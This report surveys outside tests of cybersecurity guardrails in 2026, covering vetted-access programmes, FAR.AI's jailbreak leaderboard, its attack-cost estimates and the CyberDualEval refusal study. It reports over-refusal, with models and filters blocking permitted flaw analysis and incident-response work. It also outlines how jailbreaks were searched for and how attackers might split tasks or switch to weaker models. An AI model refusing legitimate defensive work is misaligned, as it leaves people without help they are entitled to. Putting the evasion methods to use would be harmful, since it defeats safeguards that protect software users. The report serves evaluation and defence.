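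Many of the security controls also depend on customers' promises. Anthropic can see whether a customer has turned off API keys, and it applies the programme only to traffic from workspaces that meet its requirements. It cannot easily see whether a firm ran background checks or owns its laptops, so it asks the firm to attest to both. A dishonest applicant could lie, though a more common failure will probably be an honest firm that lets its standards slip after approval. OpenAI can verify one of its own requirements, because when an individual registers a hardware key, it checks signed information from the device about the key's model.

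Companies can also make mistakes in verification. OpenAI removed Blue access from some individuals after finding a technical error in its checks. It apologised and invited them to reapply, but did not promise to restore their access.

Independent researchers get the least from the new tiers. Both companies limit individual applicants to the lower tier, so a skilled researcher working alone can confirm a flaw but normally can't get help developing a full exploit. Software makers sometimes need to see a full exploit before they take a report seriously. Foreign researchers may have further trouble. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region, and its support staff can't override a failed verification. Anthropic considers whether an organisation operates under laws that could force it to hand over access. That is a reasonable worry about some governments, but an honest researcher can lose out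 because of where they live.

Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days, which helps those who sent the wrong document more than those who live in an ineligible country. People without access can still hire a partner that has it or run an open-weight model.

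## August to December 2026: outside tests of the guardrails

Most figures on how well guardrails work come from the companies that build them, and each tests its own models in its own way. In the second half of 2026, outside groups published tests that used the same requests on models from several companies.

### Two kinds of mistake

A test has to measure both how often a guardrail lets harmful requests through and how often it refuses honest work. A model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on a test made up only of harmful requests, even though it would be useless.

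Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026), in *CyberDualEval*, combine the two measurements in a score they call refusal quality. They take the share of safe requests that a model answers, add the share of risky requests that it refuses, and subtract one. Some invented models show how this works:

| Invented model | Safe requests answered | Risky requests refused | Refusal quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 0% | 100% | 0 |
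| Answers everything | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| Strict | 60% | 99% | 0.59 |
| Lenient | 95% | 64% | 0.59 |

A perfect model would score 1. The strict and lenient models get the same score, although the lenient one answers 36 times as many risky requests. Someone who thinks one working exploit does more harm than many refusals would prefer the strict model, so the two separate figures are more useful than the combined score.

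### FAR.AI's leaderboard

FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many of the leading developers, launched a public ranking of safeguards on 29 July. The ranking measures only how well models resist harmful requests. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of four companies' main models on five subjects: chemical threats, biological threats, radiological and nuclear threats, explosives, and cyberattacks.

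Each subject had 72 harmful requests. Half stated a plainly harmful aim, and the other half asked for technical details with little innocent use. The team assembled 1,500 candidate jailbreaks, mostly from publicly known techniques. A program made 1,000 of them by combining techniques at random, and an experienced red teamer designed the other 500. The team tried every candidate on a few requests and ran the promising ones on more. It called a jailbreak universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests for a subject.

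| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random candidates | Among 500 expert candidates | Estimated cost of finding one for cyber requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |

The jailbreak counts cover all five subjects, but the costs cover only cyber. The companies' results differ greatly, and on cyber requests the two strongest models cost at least 69 times as much to break as Grok 4.5.

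Newer models weren't always safer. None of the biology jailbreaks that had worked on Grok 4.3 worked on Grok 4.5, but the team found at least as many jailbreaks in every other subject, including cyber.

An automated system graded the answers. People checked 600 of its decisions and found that it had missed about 24% of the real jailbreaks (11% for cyber) but had rarely reported a jailbreak where there was none. The counts are therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

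The results are also from July, and Anthropic has since relaxed Fable's cyber classifiers twice, so a perfect result for Fable 5 doesn't guarantee one for Fable 5.2.

### How FAR.AI estimated the cost

The estimate assumes that an attacker tests the candidates one at a time. The attacker tries each candidate on eight requests and drops it unless at least half succeed. A candidate that passes goes through a longer test, about 103 requests in all, to confirm that it is reliable. The attacker stops at the first candidate that passes the longer test.

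The attacker's cost is roughly the price of one request times the average number of requests per candidate times the number of candidates the attacker has to try. For example, if a request costs 5 cents, each candidate takes 20 requests on average, and one candidate in 100 works, the attacker would expect to spend $100. Timm and colleagues raise the estimate when the successful candidates are near-copies of each other, because ten versions of one idea are harder to come across than ten different ideas.

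The dollar amounts depend heavily on these assumptions. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), puts the cost for Grok 4.5 on cyber requests at $24, using a simpler average that divides the money spent by the number of jailbreaks found. An attacker who skipped the quick first check would spend $954 on Grok and about $6,200 on Gemini. But the models ranked in the same order under every set of assumptions the team tried, so the ranking is more reliable than the dollar amounts.

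The $14,200 is a lower limit that the team calculated from having found nothing. It is the same for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so it can't show which is stronger. It covers only the cost of using the model. A real attacker would also need a toolkit like FAR.AI's, and might have to replace accounts that the vendor closed.

### The minimum standard

FAR.AI also proposes a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model meets the standard if no known or easily discovered version of these common jailbreaks can reliably make it give harmful help with cyberattacks or the other four subjects.

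The standard is deliberately low and requires only defences that other companies already use, such as separate filters on requests and answers, and monitors that check the model's reasoning or internal activations. A model that fails is clearly behind the best current practice, but passing does not rule out vulnerability to better attacks.

Anthropic and OpenAI introduced layered defences of this kind in May and July 2025, so their July 2026 results followed at least a year of work. Other developers can copy the published methods, but will probably need time to get equally good results.

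FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the AI systems they buy to meet the standard. Relying on the standard alone would be risky for cyber work, because it doesn't limit how many legitimate requests a model may refuse. A developer could pass the cyber part by making its model refuse every cybersecurity request. A government that wants its security staff to use the model would also need to measure how often it refuses legitimate requests.

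### What government testers found

Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to a model's answers, because running them at this scale would have cost too much. Expert testers at Britain's AISI do adapt their attacks and have had more success against the same companies' models.

According to the blog of Penligent, a security vendor, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 reports that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI blocked the ones it learned about, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. AISI also partly broke Fable 5's safeguards before its release. The two models' clean results on the leaderboard therefore show only that they resist common jailbreaks, and don't establish whether they can resist skilled people.

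The effort a jailbreak takes is more informative than whether one exists. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, says the institute found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. But for some kinds of malicious request, the effort experts needed to break two models released six months apart differed by a factor of 40.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's rate seems low, given that it resisted all of FAR.AI's candidate attacks. OpenAI may have used harder attacks or measured only the model's own refusals, without the separate classifiers that also protect it.

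Refusals can also depend on the type of request. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), a US government evaluation of an open-weight model, used 30 cyber requests with an openly malicious or unauthorised purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when the testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it refused none of the ten tasks in which CAISI had it develop an exploit step by step.

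A test that used only the first set would have made GLM-5.2's safeguards look fairly good. FAR.AI's cyber results have the same problem. They come from chat questions, so they show whether a model will give harmful advice, but not whether it will carry out a long attack as an agent.

### CyberDualEval: three requests about one flaw

CyberDualEval, published in November, measures both kinds of mistake. Researchers from two American universities and the company depthfirst built it from 430 vulnerable programs and security puzzles. For each one, they make three separate requests:

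1. Analysis: find a flaw in the code and explain it.
2. Proof of concept: demonstrate that a described flaw is real, with as little as possible beyond that.
3. Exploit: use the flaw to achieve an attacker's goal, such as running code on the target or taking private information.

The researchers count all analysis as safe and all exploits as risky. Proofs of concept are harder to classify, because some only make a program crash while others are almost complete attacks. Three security experts therefore gave each one a Task Weaponization Score, which estimates how far a correct, minimal answer would take an attacker:

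| Score | What the answer provides | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Evidence that the flaw exists and can be reached | 99 |
| 2 | Limited control, not enough for an attack | 58 |
| 3 | A powerful capability that still needs some work | 80 |
| 4 | A working attack, or one that needs only trivial changes | 193 |

The main results treat scores of 1 and 2 as safe. This gives 587 safe requests and 703 risky ones.

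To check the score, the researchers gave two open-weight models working proofs of concept and asked them to build exploits. This help raised DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's successes from 15 to 26 out of 27 on tasks that scored 4, and from 14 to 17 out of 24 on tasks that scored 3. MiMo V2.6 Pro improved from 21 to 26 on the tasks that scored 4 and from 11 to 18 on those that scored 3. The score seems to measure something real, at least at the upper levels.

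But the experts often disagreed about individual tasks. Two of them gave the same score only 52.5% of the time and agreed on whether a task was safe or risky 82.4% of the time. A classifier is unlikely to reliably separate safe tasks from risky ones if experienced people can't.

### How ten models did

The researchers tested seven closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI and three open-weight models. Five of the closed models refused every request for a proof of concept or an exploit, but they also refused 28% to 62% of all safe requests. The table shows three of these five along with GLM-5.3, which refused nothing. The analysis column is calculated from the published totals.

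| Model | Analysis requests answered | All safe requests answered | Risky requests refused | Refusal quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 99% | 72.4% | 100% | 0.724 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76% | 55.5% | 100% | 0.555 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 51% | 37.6% | 100% | 0.376 |
| GLM-5.3 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0 |

GPT-6 Astra did best, but it did so by following something close to a simple rule of explaining flaws and refusing to demonstrate them. A model that followed this rule perfectly would score 0.733. Astra's result also depends on whether proofs of concept count as risky or safe. It would have answered 99% of the safe requests if all proofs of concept counted as risky, but only 49% if all proofs of concept counted as safe.

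Opus 5.5 refused about half of the requests to find and explain a flaw, which is surprising because Anthropic lets everyone use Opus 5 to look for vulnerabilities in source code. If the same rule applies to Opus 5.5, its classifiers were blocking a lot of permitted work. This may be because many of the tasks also let the model interact with a running copy of the vulnerable program, which could look like penetration testing.

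The other two closed models refused less often but were not good at telling low-risk requests from high-risk ones. Claude Opus 4.8 refused more of the safer proofs of concept (93.0%) than of the more dangerous ones (75.8%). GPT-5.6 Terra refused about 4% of the safer ones and 13% of the more dangerous ones.

Of the closed models' refusals, 99.5% came from filters that the companies run alongside the models, not from the models themselves. This is fairly good news for defenders, since a company can adjust a filter without retraining the model. But a filter change could also quickly make these results out of date.

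A late refusal may not stop an attacker. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra left behind 12 working proofs of concept or exploits for requests they ended up refusing, because the filter triggered after the model had done the work. GPT-6 Astra almost always refused immediately.

The researchers also tested whether explaining the reason for a request helps. On a set of 50 tasks, it made little difference to three of five models. Opus 5.5 answered fewer safe requests when they came with an explanation, so an honest defender who gives more context can get less help from it. GPT-5.6 Terra refused fewer risky requests when given an explanation.

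### How far to trust the refusal figures

CyberDualEval probably overstates how often Claude models would refuse a user. When a filter redirected a request from Opus 5.5 to an older model, the researchers stopped the run and counted it as a refusal. In Anthropic's own apps, the user would normally have received the older model's answer.

In another respect the test understates the problem, because it counts every exploit request as risky and credits a model for refusing even when the person asking is an authorised penetration tester. To find out how often models refuse such people legitimate help, researchers would need requests from users whose authorisation they had checked, including users with vetted access.

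The test may also exaggerate how much the risky answers would help attackers, because many of the tasks involve flaws that already have public exploits. On Anthropic's severity scale for jailbreaks, an answer that only reproduces a public exploit might count as no gain.

Each model also had only one attempt at each request. This matters little for a model that refused all 703 risky requests, but small differences between the others could be due to chance.

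### Refusals during a real attack

There is much less evidence about defenders at work. The clearest case is from July 2026, when OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face. According to Saebo and colleagues, Hugging Face found that leading models refused to help with critical parts of its response, so it switched to self-hosted open-weight models.

This case shows that a model can wrongly refuse to help while a company is responding to an attack, though one case can't show how often this happens. Investigators have to examine malicious code and stolen credentials, and a filter may mistake that work for an attack. A company in this position can't wait days for a vendor to approve its application for vetted access, so it would need to have that access already or have another model ready.

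CrowdStrike's *When AI Guardrails Expose Vulnerabilities*, from October, points out that a guardrail's reaction to code can be a sign that the code has a flaw, so refusals can be useful to defenders.

### Attackers with more time and money

A cost of $14,200 might deter a casual attacker, but an intelligence service or a successful ransomware group could easily afford it, and could also pay for the adaptive methods that FAR.AI left out. AISI's tests give some idea of what skilled people can do in hours or days, but not of what a large team could do in six months.

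Ordinary persistence can make attacks on a model more likely to succeed. Cisco tested 15 models on harmful requests that were not specific to cybersecurity, first with single messages and then with longer conversations. In the longer conversations, the success rate rose from 2.74% to 24.68% against GPT-5.4 and from 2.19% to 11.16% against Claude Opus 4.5. The rate fell for some other models, so single-message results can't simply be scaled up to predict how often a persistent attacker would succeed.

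These tests also leave out some of the defenses a persistent attacker would face. A vendor that sees thousands of blocked requests can close the account or watch it more closely, and OpenAI says Astra's safeguards are better at taking earlier conversations into account. A test that looks at one conversation at a time doesn't measure these defenses.

### Work split between accounts and models

Neither FAR.AI nor CyberDualEval tested an attacker who divides the work among several accounts or companies.

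The closest test is a small experiment in which GPT-5.6 Terra received all three requests about a flaw in one continuous session, so the earlier requests could indicate where the work was heading. It refused 41 times, compared with 44 when each request started a new session. Its filter evidently made little use of the extra context, and it would have had even less information if the work had been spread over several accounts.

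To test the guardrails against a task split into parts, testers would have to judge the combined result, because each answer might be harmless by itself. They would also need several vendors to cooperate to show whether the vendors' monitoring could connect the parts.

### Turning to the weakest model

FAR.AI argues that if one model refuses an attacker, the attacker will probably try others, so security depends greatly on the weakest models attackers can use. This is plausible, and investigators have already found attackers using several companies' models. But the leaderboard only measures how hard each model is to break and doesn't cover what people do after a refusal. Some may give up, while others may make enough attempts for a vendor to notice them.

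The model with the weakest guardrails also has to be good enough for the job. The three open-weight models completed 59% to 64% of the risky requests that CyberDualEval could check automatically, and they hardly ever refused. For known flaws like those tested, an attacker would lose little by switching to one of these models. A harder target could be different, since Kimi K3.1 Pro failed the Zero Energy simulation that two closed models had solved.

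Measuring how many attackers switch models would require following them from one to the next, but the vendor that refused them usually can't see where they go.
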